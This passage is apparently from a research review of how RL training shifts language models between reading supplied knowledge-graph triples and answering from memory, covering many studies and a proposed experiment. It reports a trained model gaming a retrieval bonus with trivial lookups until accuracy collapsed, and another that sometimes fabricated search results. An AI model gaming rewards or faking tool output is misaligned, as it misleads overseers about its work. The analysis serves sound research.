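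This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives it for any number of fixed strategies. It holds exactly only for an idealised update that measures each step by how much the output probabilities change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with ordinary gradient steps the factor p(1 − p) is squared. The strategy at 1% then grows about 640 times more slowly than the one at 50%. Neither the squaring nor the division by the standard deviation changes whether a strategy grows or shrinks on a single question.

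In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same algebra to correct and incorrect chains of thought. They assume that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do, and conclude that GRPO makes correct chains more common. We can't assume the same advantage for reading the supplied facts over answering from memory, because a model's memory can be more accurate than the facts it receives. Their result also concerns averages, so a kind of false chain that usually reaches the right answer, like the one that puts Marie Curie's birth in Kraków, could still become more common.

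"Success" here means that the scoring program accepts the answer. Rad and colleagues model a program that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If it makes these errors at the same rates for both strategies, the gap q_c − q_m is multiplied by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Learning slows as J falls towards zero and reverses if J is negative. When they added artificial errors to the scoring of Python problems, a small model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

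Scoring errors could do more damage if they affect answers read from the context more than answers recalled from memory, or the reverse. Suppose the triples name a facility's new operator but the reference answer still names the old one. The scorer would reject the correct answer from the triples and accept the outdated one from memory, so training would push the model away from correct context.

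### Predictions for four kinds of training data

The success rates in this table are invented, but they show how the prediction changes with the training data.

| Training data | q_c | q_m | Predicted effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar facts, complete triples | 90% | 30% | Rises |
| Noisy triples, some wrong or missing | 35% | 50% | Falls |
| Familiar facts, complete triples | 98% | 98% | Little or no consistent push |
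| No triples | none | 50% | No direct push |

**Complete context.** Cheng and colleagues' results with text search fit the first row. Their three-billion-parameter model answered 14% of a set of search-engine questions without searching and 25% when a prompt told it to search. They then trained it with an outcome reward plus a bonus for answering directly. After training, it searched 3.3 times per question instead of 2.2 and seemed to depend more on what it found. When the researchers replaced the fact that contained the answer, 4.9% of the model's previously correct answers stayed the same, compared with 6.9% before training. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 6.1% to 4.6%. These changes are small, and each percentage covers only the questions that the model had searched for and answered correctly, so the questions differ before and after training. A second score,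 which also counts correct answers given without a search, fell slightly for the smaller model, from 0.930 to 0.917.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, varied the quality of the search engine during RL. Training was more stable with a strong engine. With an engine that returned random passages, the model learned to avoid searching, as the formula predicts. With a weak keyword-matching engine, it searched often and inefficiently. The two-strategy case doesn't cover the weak-engine result, because a model that finds nothing useful can search again, and an outcome reward doesn't penalize the extra search. The number of searches is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a model can search and then answer from memory.

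When a fact is familiar, remembering it and reading it from the context both nearly always succeed, so most groups contain only right answers and have no effect. Chance can still move p, because each group is a small sample. Training may also weakly favour whichever habit is already more common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that with ordinary gradient steps, if the mixture also contains a worse strategy, such as guessing, the more common of two equally good strategies extends its lead over the other. RL could therefore strengthen a habit of remembering even though reading works just as well.

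If the training prompts never contain triples, the reward can only favour better recall, as in Yang and colleagues' closed-book training, or better reasoning. The context gain would then probably shrink because q_m had risen. The formula does not predict how such a model treats triples supplied later, since that depends on how habits learned without triples carry over to prompts that contain them.

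A real training set mixes these conditions. A model that can tell them apart could learn to use the triples when they look relevant and answer from memory when they don't. If it can't, the average push across all the questions determines which it learns to rely on. Dividing by the standard deviation can change that average, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

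### Where a real network departs from the formula

The derivation treats q_c and q_m as fixed, but training changes both. Reading might start with the higher success rate and fall behind as recall improves, which would reverse the direction of the push during training. Wen and colleagues expect the equivalent gap between correct and incorrect chains to widen as the model improves, but the gap between reading and memory could just as well narrow.

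Real attempts also mix the strategies. A model may take Warsaw from a triple and the Vistula from memory, and the reward then reinforces the whole attempt.

Another assumption is that each question has its own p. A network uses the same weights for every question, so a habit rewarded on one kind of question can spread to another. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this by training a small model to play two roles on multiple-choice questions that differed only in whether they were labelled A or B. "Alice" answered the A questions and refused the B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. After RL on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Accuracy on B questions also fell to zero in a model with 27 billion parameters. By analogy, RL on familiar facts could make a model read less when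 asked about private facts, where it most needs to read. But Barzdukas and colleagues built their models so that each role was useless on half the questions, and reading and memory are unlikely to separate so neatly in an ordinary model.

*OR Else* (2026) describes a known bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses. Reasoning that quotes several triples is often longer than reasoning that recalls the answer from memory, so the bias might push a model towards the supplied facts whether or not they make its answers more accurate.

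### A test with a known memory and known evidence

In most language models, nobody knows exactly how strong a remembered fact is or how much evidence should override it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on text puzzles they generated themselves.

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For example, a locked chest may have a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key, which is the default tool, works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. After any failure, the model receives only the word "nothing", which doesn't show whether the key has jammed or the rule has changed.

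Let v be the share of games in which the rule has changed. After k failures of the key, the probability that this is one of those games is:

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v at 5%, π(k) is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the model has time for only one more attempt, the hammer works with probability π(k) and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π(k)), so the hammer is more likely to work once π(k) exceeds about 0.44.

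The training games came from a scripted player that knew these probabilities and switched with probability π(k). Each model saw nine million games, and most of the models had 10.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then measured the switch probability, s(k), which compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two tools after k failures:

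s(k) = P(alternative tool) / (P(alternative tool) + P(default tool))

Before RL, the models split their choices between the tools roughly in line with π(k), as the scripted player did. RL used GRPO without the KL penalty or the division, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. In the table, the chances of success with one attempt remaining follow from the rules of the game, and the switch probabilities are measured averages.

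| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Chance that switching works | Chance that the default works | s(k) before RL | s(k) after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 35% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 25% | 67% | 84% |

In each row the model moved towards the tool that was more likely to work, as the two-strategy formula predicts. RL made the models more decisive in both directions rather than more stubborn, even though the key works in most games. Their choices no longer matched the ideal beliefs, because the reward depended on good choices, not accurate probabilities. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible player.

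### Why some runs never learned to switch

These models already tried the hammer fairly often before RL. To make switching rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player who switched only after the key had failed four times, which was too late to help. Depending on the mix, the training games showed a switch in anywhere from one in 23 to one in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures.

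At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 RL runs learned to switch. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and RL cut the small probability the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The formula predicts slow growth here, probably because it averages over all the groups a model might produce, while a single run samples only some of them. If almost none of its groups contains a winning switch, the key is the only tool that earns a reward.

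Most runs learned to switch either for all nine rules under test or for none of them. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. One run never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, but its switch probability for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. The models seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, which again contradicts the assumption that each question has its own p.

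Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched in time and won. The expected number of such groups can be calculated before RL begins by adding up each group's chance of containing one. That chance is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that a single attempt at the group's problem switches in time and wins, and N is the number of attempts in the group. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when the expected number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

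The number of groups with a winner matters more than the number of winning attempts, because a second winner in the same group adds little. Suppose the rule has changed in 5% of problems, and 2% of attempts at those problems switch and win. A run of 102,400 attempts would contain about 102 winning switches on average, whatever the group size. These would be spread across about 99 groups if each group had four attempts, but only about 20 if each had 256. Small groups also did better in the experiments. When switching was most frequent, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four and one of ten with groups of 256.

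With more training, runs could also succeed when switching was rare. With switching at one in 232, runs with four or eight times the usual budget succeeded in 15 of 20 cases, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, in groups of 256, raised the successes from one run in ten to all ten. A strong KL penalty or dividing by the standard deviation raised the required number of successful groups by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, so the figure of 35 is specific to this world and training recipe.

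### From failed keys to supplied triples

When a key fails in these games, the model sees from its own attempt that its first choice didn't work. A triple is a statement supplied by someone else, so a model that reads (Warsaw, lies on, Danube) gets no such signal before it answers and must judge whether to trust the source. Applying the results to knowledge graphs is therefore an inference, and so is applying them to large models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the later training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, made it switch more readily after a failure. They couldn't run the RL experiment on it because it made too many invalid moves to play whole games.

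If the count of successful groups carries over, the risk depends on how the facts reach the model. Finished models easily read triples in a prompt, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's near-perfect scores on fictional drugs show, so a model that starts RL with similar skill would produce many groups in which reading them succeeds. A model that has to find the facts through several queries and unfamiliar entity codes might rarely succeed at first. RL could then strengthen its reliance on memory even where the graph would give better answers. Supervised examples before RL, like the 5,000 that Sun and Kazakov used, should make early successes more common, and a reward for useful queries or well-supported steps could directly favour reading.

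## Does RL improve recall from memory, so that supplied facts add less?

Supplied triples could add less to a model's accuracy after RL even if the model uses them as well as before, because it may have become better at answering from memory. Closed-book studies show that RL improves recall, including of facts that were not in the RL training data. Better recall should shrink the gain from supplied triples for public facts, which were probably in the model's pretraining data, but not for private or new facts.

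### Recall without any reasoning

Yang and colleagues measured recall with as little help from reasoning as possible. They ran GRPO on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using one-hop questions and an instruction to answer with a single entity and no reasoning. The reward was 1 if a larger model judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. They also removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training questions, so the models couldn't score better by learning test answers during RL. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

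| Question set | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| PopQA (includes little-known entities) | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA (deliberately hard) | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The other two models also improved on the first three sets and hardly changed on SimpleQA.

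The judge's mistakes probably account for a little of the measured improvement in recall. People checked 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that they rejected, but it rejected 11 correct answers from before RL and only 5 from after. Correct answers rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count and from 56 to 64 by the human count, though these samples are small.

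### How reachable an answer was before training

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had learned facts from plain statements got none of them right when the request took the form of a list, but got 94.8% right when the request ended in "is".

Yang and colleagues measured how easily the model could produce each correct answer before RL by sampling 128 answers per question and counting the correct ones. They then tested the model after RL on test questions where its most probable answer had originally been wrong. It correctly answered about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6% to 13% of those with none.

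A score of zero out of 128 doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact. If the model had a 1% chance of giving the right answer each time, all 128 samples would be wrong about 28% of the time. Larger samples also suggest that RL mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall. After RL, the models did as well with one or two attempts per question as they had with 16 or 32 before, but with 256 attempts the difference between the models before and after RL mostly disappeared.

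The hardest training questions contributed the most. Questions that the model never got right in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on these alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. An equally large set that the model usually got right produced only 31%. This fits how GRPO works, since a rare success on a hard question has a large advantage, while a group of attempts that are all correct has no effect on the weights. Successes can also be too rare, which may be why training on SimpleQA failed. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, fewer correct answers earned a reward, and Llama's score on Natural Questions rose by only 2 points instead of 16.

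### Recall in models that reason

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. An exact match earned a reward of 1, and a longer answer that contained the reference earned 0.5. Training raised the share of exact matches from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of this gain came from better phrasing. When a second model extracted the answers before scoring, the score rose only from 60.1% before training to 70.0% after. On that measure, the model also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, though it had not trained on either.

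The trained model's reasoning grew only slightly longer and didn't look consistently better. Often the model just named the right answer earlier. Together with the results from models that didn't reason, this suggests that RL can improve recall without teaching a better method of reasoning.

Working through a hierarchy step by step does seem to help models recall the facts in it. In one medical classification, 57.95 is the code for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly may reach it by first recalling the chapter and the range of codes around it. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested eight pairs of models on such codes, each with an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%, a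 gap of 23.7 points. A prompt that told both models to work through the hierarchy raised V3 to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%, which cut the gap to 7.5 points. V3 therefore had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack, but didn't retrieve it without the prompt. With the same prompt, the chat model slightly overtook the reasoning model in three of the other pairs.

The advantage of reasoning may also depend on how many steps the model has to recall. Zhang and colleagues gave V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes and asked for the nearest category that contained both. V3 recalled the short paths more accurately than R1, but R1 was more accurate on longer ones, though there were only 20 questions at each length.

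The two models in a pair can differ in more than RL, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two smaller models on obscure facts that the models had probably never seen, then tested them on well-documented facts that the models had previously failed to recall. The two sets of facts involved different relations. RL raised accuracy on the test facts from zero to 10.1% in one model and 7.1% in the other, compared with less than 1% after supervised fine-tuning. RL thus helped the models recall some stored facts, but they still failed to recall about nine in ten.

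The supervised models had learned from reference answers. When the smaller model learned from a fixed set of its own correct answers instead, it recalled 2.4% of the test facts. When it generated new answers throughout training and learned from the correct ones, it recalled 9.6%, almost as many as with RL. Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage for RL over a similar procedure, so the two studies differ on how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. In both, imitating fixed examples improved recall much less than RL did. A supervised model trained on fixed examples may therefore still benefit more from supplied facts than an RL-trained one simply because its recall improved less.

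### Known, inferable and new facts

Better recall can't supply a fact the model never learned. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured how much a graph helps in that case. In their main test, a separate model, GPT-4.1, found the entities in each question, wrote a query for the graph and corrected the query if it failed. The four models under test all received the same results, so their skill at writing queries made no difference. On fictional drugs and diseases, the graph raised accuracy by about 77 points on average. On the benchmark that mixes fictional and textbook facts, it raised accuracy on the fictional ones by 68 to 78 points. On medical exam questions, the same procedure with a public graph changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

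The exam result is weaker evidence that the models already knew what was in the public graph. The smallest model got 28.7% of the questions wrong without the graph, so it had plenty of room to improve, but the graph added only 1.4 points. The model may have known the facts but misdiagnosed the patient, or the queries may not have returned the facts it needed. About 82% of the queries returned something, but not necessarily the fact that decided the question.

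Mandarapu and Kunkunuru refined their conclusion because most of the 13 drugs approved in 2026 had names that revealed the answer. An exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't indicate the disease. Without the graph, the models answered correctly in one of 12 attempts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru therefore expect a graph to help only when a fact is neither in the training data nor inferable from the question.

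RL could improve inference as well as recall. A model might then identify more of the 2026 drugs without the graph, so its context gain would shrink even on facts it had never seen. Private graphs can also contain facts a model can infer, such as which department a payroll manager works in, so a test of new facts needs names and relations from which the answers can't be inferred.

### Context gains in models trained to search

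*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports enough scores to calculate a context gain before and after RL on public questions. Before RL, passages from Wikipedia raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model by an average of 21.5 points on three general question sets and 5.4 points on four multi-hop sets. After RL, the gains were 13.1 and 10.1 points. Better recall would explain the smaller gain on general questions, while the larger gain on multi-hop questions suggests that RL also improved searching or reading. The comparison is loose because the two scores after RL came from separate models, one trained to search and one trained to answer alone. The search model could also search repeatedly, while the original model received passages only once.

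Whether passages help more or less after RL can also depend on how the model is prompted when it has none. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-billion-parameter model on the same general question sets, and its scores show that passages added an average of 20.9 points after RL. Before RL, they added 27.5 points if the model answered directly when it had no passages, and 18.9 points if it reasoned first. Lin and colleagues also trained one model both to answer alone and to search, and it matched models trained only for each task, so better recall and better searching can develop together.

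Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of memory either. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of a set of hard search questions without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points. Its better memory may have left less for search to add, or the model may have been worse at searching.

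### The closest existing test

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter model on mathematical proof problems before and after RL, both with and without a textbook it could search and read. The textbook contained no solutions to the exercises.

| | Without textbook | With textbook | Context gain |
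|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55.7% | 51.5% | −4.2 points |
| After RL | 71.7% | 79.5% | +7.8 points |

RL improved the model's unaided proofs by 16 points, yet the gain from having the textbook in context also rose, by 12 points. The trained model seems to have used the textbook's content. Removing the section a problem came from and the neighbouring sections lowered accuracy to 74.6%, while removing the same number of other sections left it at 79.8%.

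However, the reward included a bonus for correct proofs in attempts that used the textbook, and the training gave less credit to unhelpful lookups. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, accuracy with the textbook available still rose to 74.9%, but the share of attempts that opened it fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. They suggest that the model consulted the textbook less because it could solve more problems alone. They don't report how this version performed without the textbook, so its context gain is unknown. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a model trained with RL to use a search tool also answered more questions correctly without searching. That could reflect better recall, or fewer searches for answers it could already recall.

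The same change during RL may therefore both improve the model's recall and make it use supplied facts less, and this reduced use might carry over to questions it can't answer from memory.

### How to test the prediction directly

None of these studies compares public and new facts in one model before and after RL. Kong and colleagues come closest, but they used public textbooks, and their proofs required far more than recalling facts.

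A direct test could start from Yang and colleagues' design. The experimenter would sort public questions by how often the model recalls the answer in 128 samples, and write fictional questions with the same relations and number of hops. They would then train the model with RL on a separate set of public questions, without triples. Before and after training, the model would answer both test sets with and without the same triples.

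Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly with the triples, both before and after RL. Among questions it originally got wrong without them, the context gain starts at 90 points. Yang and colleagues' recall rates then predict the following gains after RL:

| Facts | Correct samples before RL | Accuracy without triples after RL | Context gain after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 65 or more of 128 | 84% | 6 points |
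| Public | 9 to 16 of 128 | 52% | 38 points |
| Public | 0 of 128 | 6–13% | 77–84 points |
| Fictional | 0 of 128 | 0% | 90 points |

If the gain for fictional facts also fell, better recall could not explain the drop, and the model would probably have become worse at using the triples. If that gain stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might still read triples about unfamiliar entities but ignore those about familiar ones. Ignoring a correct triple does not lower accuracy when the model remembers the same fact, so the experimenter would also have to alter some of the public triples and see whether the answers change.

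## What happens to a model's use of a knowledge graph during RL?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which two copies of a model go through RL, one with knowledge-graph triples and one without, and each copy then answers questions with and without triples. Existing studies give a model access to a graph during RL and measure some of the changes. In some studies the model came to rely on its memory, while in others it made better use of the graph.

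Running the GRACE benchmark on the same model before and after RL would show whether training made it rely more or less on the triples in its context. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes GRACE, a set of questions about Wikidata that each come with four versions of the surrounding triples. The first version is intact, the second lacks a triple on the answer path, the third replaces that path with false copies, and the fourth has both the true path and the false copies. A method's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. When the triples contained only the false path, existing methods that read them scored between −36 and −74. Methods that ignored the triples were at a disadvantage when the triples were correct.

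### One model under six rewards

In a May 2026 study, Sun and Kazakov varied the reward while keeping the task and tools the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on ComplexWebQuestions. The model could use its four graph commands for up to five turns per question.

Their main measure is the correct-via-tool rate, the percentage of all 3,531 test questions for which the model's answer is an exact match and contains an entity from the graph's results. To measure the context gain, they also let the model try each of 500 questions 16 times with the graph and 16 times without it. A question counted as solved if any of the 16 attempts was right.

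Each new design was meant to fix a failure of an earlier one. The table shows six designs, each at the training step Sun and Kazakov report for it.

| Design | What earned the reward | Exact match | Correct via tool | Queries per question | Gain from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The final answer | 0% | – | 0–1 | – |
| Stepwise | The answer, valid queries, a correct relation, and queries that match the reasoning | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 | −0.4 points |
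| Variety | The answer, using different commands, and getting non-empty results | 32.2% | 3.03% | 2.3 | +14.2 points |
| Variety with a stronger KL penalty | The same | 38.4% | 3.77% | 3.0 | +11.4 points |
| Quotation | The answer, using different commands, and returned entities that appear in the answer | 39.5% | 9.57% | 3.0 | – |
| Own successes | The same as Variety, after supervised training on the model's own good attempts | 40.0% | 5.81% | 3.0 | +11.5 points |

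The last gain comes from a separate test on 200 questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

The zero for the answer-only reward shows little about where the model got its answers, because none of the model's 3,531 outputs had the required format and so none could score. In a second run with different settings, the output contained the right answer for 36% of the questions, but every output still had the wrong format.

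With the stepwise reward, the model queried the graph but didn't rely on it to answer questions. It made one query per question and always chose the command that lists the relations leading out of an entity, which never returns an empty list. The model solved as many questions without the graph as with it, so its right answers must have come almost entirely from memory. Only 1 of the 3,531 answers was both right and reached through the tool, but that figure alone is weak evidence because a list of relations contains no entities for the answer to match.

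The model trained with the variety reward benefited from the graph at first. But by step 150 it had begun to put queries in the wrong part of its output, and by step 250 its exact-match score was close to zero. A KL penalty five times as strong kept training stable for at least 400 steps. For the last design, Sun and Kazakov collected 14,082 attempts in which this more stable model had answered correctly and quoted an entity from the graph. They trained a new model on these attempts before RL, and four runs with different random seeds averaged 40.2%.

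These results compare models after different kinds of RL. They are weak evidence of how RL changed the supervised starting model, because that model answered almost nothing correctly. It made 4.96 queries per question, close to the limit, and may have run out of turns.

### The rise and collapse under the quotation reward

Training with the quotation reward began from the stabilised variety model. Over 250 steps, the correct-via-tool rate rose from 3.77% to 9.57%, while the model kept making three queries per question. Within the next 50 steps, exact match fell from 39.5% to zero and the model dropped to one query per question. The same thing happened in all four runs, each with a different seed. Formatting can't explain the whole drop in exact match, because the share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere also fell, from 46.1% to 12.1%.

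Sun and Kazakov attribute this to the model finding an easier way to earn the retrieval bonus, which was the share of its queries that returned an entity in its answer. On the river question, a model that works through the graph properly makes four queries, and only the last returns an entity in its answer, so it earns a quarter of the bonus. A model that only looks up Marie Curie's husband and answers "Pierre Curie" earns the full bonus.

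They call this a hypothesis, but two findings support it. Total reward peaked at step 300, after accuracy had already collapsed. When they gave the bonus only after two different queries had returned results, three runs continued to steps 300, 350 and 400 without collapsing. Replacing the empty lists with messages about what had gone wrong didn't prevent the collapse in either of two runs. These follow-up tests used only 200 questions.

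The rise before the collapse also added few correct answers. Answers correct via the tool went from 133 to 338, but answers correct via memory fell from 1,218 to 1,054, so the total grew by only 41. The model may have started looking up answers in the graph that it used to recall. Or it may have kept recalling the answers while learning to retrieve the matching entities, since the reward was the same either way. Testing the model without the graph could distinguish these explanations, but Sun and Kazakov don't report such a test for this design.

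### What the correct-via-tool rate misses

Even at the peak, only 338 of about 1,395 correct answers, roughly a quarter, counted as reached through the graph. The true share is probably higher. If a model finds Warsaw in the graph and then recalls that the Vistula runs through it, the answer counts as memory, even though the model might not have reached it without the graph.

The model trained on its own successes provides some evidence of this undercount. With one attempt per question, it correctly answered 38.4% of a 200-question sample with the graph and 26.4% without it, a difference of 12 points. Its correct-via-tool rate on the full test was 5.81%, so if all its other correct answers had come from memory, removing the graph should have lowered its accuracy by about 6 points. But the two figures come from different samples, and a model trained to query before it answers might do badly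 without its tools for reasons unrelated to the missing facts.

The correct-via-tool rate can also overstate how much the model uses the graph, because it counts answers the model already knew. Sun and Kazakov split the test questions by whether the original Qwen model answered them correctly at least once in ten attempts. For the model trained on its own successes, the rate was 10.1% on the 975 questions the original model could answer and 4.2% on the 2,556 it could not. The rate was therefore higher where the model needed the graph less. Easier questions may also be easier to look up, and the figures don't show whether the correct answers came from the graph or from the model's memory.

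On the 2,556 harder questions, the stepwise model scored 18.3% while barely using the graph, and the model trained on its own successes scored 26.9%. The stepwise model's score suggests that much of what RL added was better recall, as in the closed-book experiments, or answers in the right form.

The model's main difficulty was finding facts that were in the graph. A check of the graph found an answer within two hops for 99.5% of the questions, so missing facts don't explain the low rates. Sun and Kazakov attribute 95.4% of the retrieval-related errors to the model's search and 4.6% to reading the answer off the results. Substituting the correct relation in every query raised accuracy by only 0.20 points, and substituting a correct entity raised it by 0.42, so the searches apparently went wrong in more than one place at a time.

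### A model that stopped querying

Sun and Kazakov applied their last recipe to a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the first, it could answer questions at the start, so the effect of RL is easier to see.

| Stage | Attempts that included a query | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 44.4% | 28.4% |
| After 50 steps of RL | 0.1% | 32.7% |
| After 100 steps of RL | 0.0% | 34.5% |

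RL made the model stop using the graph entirely, and accuracy went up. This is the clearest example in these studies of RL moving a model from using a graph to relying on its memory. It is hard to explain because the recipe gave three quarters of the reward for using the commands and getting results, so the two-strategy formula would predict more queries. Sun and Kazakov don't identify the cause.

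They also gave the four commands to GPT-4o, a much larger model, without training it on the task. Only 6.2% of its outputs contained the right answer, and in a sample of 200, about 78% reported that the information couldn't be retrieved. Yet in *KG-Hopper*, Wang and Yu (2026) found that GPT-4o answers 41.8% of the questions in the same dataset from memory. The two studies score answers differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that when the graph returned nothing, GPT-4o often didn't give answers it could have given from memory. The trained Qwen and Llama models did give answers from memory in that situation. A reward for right answers would encourage this, since it gives no credit for reporting a failed search.

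### Swapping the graph after training

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports much more favourable results for KG-R1, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses the same four commands. Part of the model's reward depends on whether each query is valid and returns something, and part on whether a correct answer appears anywhere in what the graph returned. KG-R1 correctly answered 65.3% of questions on ComplexWebQuestions and 82.8% on WebQSP, where most questions need only one or two hops.

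After training KG-R1 on WebQSP, the researchers connected it to the graphs for four other question sets without further training. Two use the public graph Freebase, as WebQSP does, and two use Wikidata, which has different relations. The table compares KG-R1 with a larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no graph.

| Questions | Graph | Larger model, no graph | KG-R1 with the new graph |
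|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (one hop) | Freebase | 10.3% | 69.2% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 8.1% | 68.6% |
| T-REx | Wikidata | 22.8% | 83.4% |
| QALD-10en | Wikidata | 17.4% | 42.0% |

Better recall could hardly explain gaps of 25 to 60 points, so KG-R1 must have taken many of its answers from graphs it had never seen in training. This is good evidence that a model can still use a graph after RL, but it doesn't show that RL made the model rely on graphs more. The study reports no score for the three-billion-parameter model with the same tools before RL, or for the trained model without a graph. Systems without RL can also do well on these questions. One that prompts the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in several stages averaged 72.2% across the four sets, compared with 77.5% for KG-R1.

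The conditions also made retrieval easier, because the researchers built a small graph for each question by searching outwards from both the entities in the question and the correct answers. The scoring may also have been lenient. When asked which film written by Mike Jefferies starred Nick Cannon, KG-R1 returned four films, only one of them correct, and the definition of the score seems to allow such a list to count as a hit.

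KG-R1 didn't get all its answers from the graph either. On ComplexWebQuestions, it answered 65.3% of questions correctly, but its search results contained a correct answer for only 52.1%. It therefore answered at least 13% of the questions correctly without retrieving the answer, which is about a fifth of those it got right. The share that didn't depend on the graph could be higher, since KG-R1 may have remembered some of the answers it also retrieved. Without the reward for retrieving a correct answer, the share of questions whose search results contained a correct answer fell by 7.1 points, but accuracy fell by only 2.7, so the model could apparently answer some of the affected questions anyway.

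This success also depended on the training method. With PPO, an older RL method, accuracy on the same questions was 35.7%, and the model sometimes fabricated its search results.

### A graph the model writes for itself

A third system, KBEVO, uses one model trained both to write the graph and to read it (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*). The model first reads source documents and writes triples. It then answers a question by querying the graph with entity-relation pairs, and software inserts the matching values into its reasoning.

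In each round of GRPO, the model writes four graphs for a question and makes eight attempts to answer from each. The reward for an attempt is its F1 score against the reference answer, and the reward for a graph is the average score of its eight attempts. The model gets no separate reward for looking up facts in the graph. Training raised average accuracy on four sets of questions from 36.2% to 41.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 36.8% to 46.6% for one with four billion.

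Noonan and colleagues also had a larger model judge whether each answer was based on the retrieved triples. They call an answer fully grounded if every key claim in it can be traced to a lookup. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model, and its first three rows combine separate figures for two groups of answers.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34% | 41% |
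| Fully grounded answers | 49% | 57% |
| Answers with no basis in the lookups | 28% | 21% |
| Chains that retrieved at least one unsupported triple | 9% | 42% |
| Unsupported triples in the graph | 1.5% | 6.2% |

RL made the model rely more on its graph and made the graph less trustworthy. A triple counts as unsupported if the source document doesn't state or directly imply it, so some of these triples may be true. Each chain includes several lookups, so a fairly small rise in unsupported triples led to a large rise in chains that retrieved at least one.

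These triples don't seem to be the reason for the higher accuracy, since removing them from the graph raised accuracy from 41.2% to 43.6%. Among chains that retrieved only supported triples, the share of fully grounded answers still rose, from 50% before RL to 68% after. This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because such chains fell from 91% of the total to 58%, and their questions may have become easier on average.

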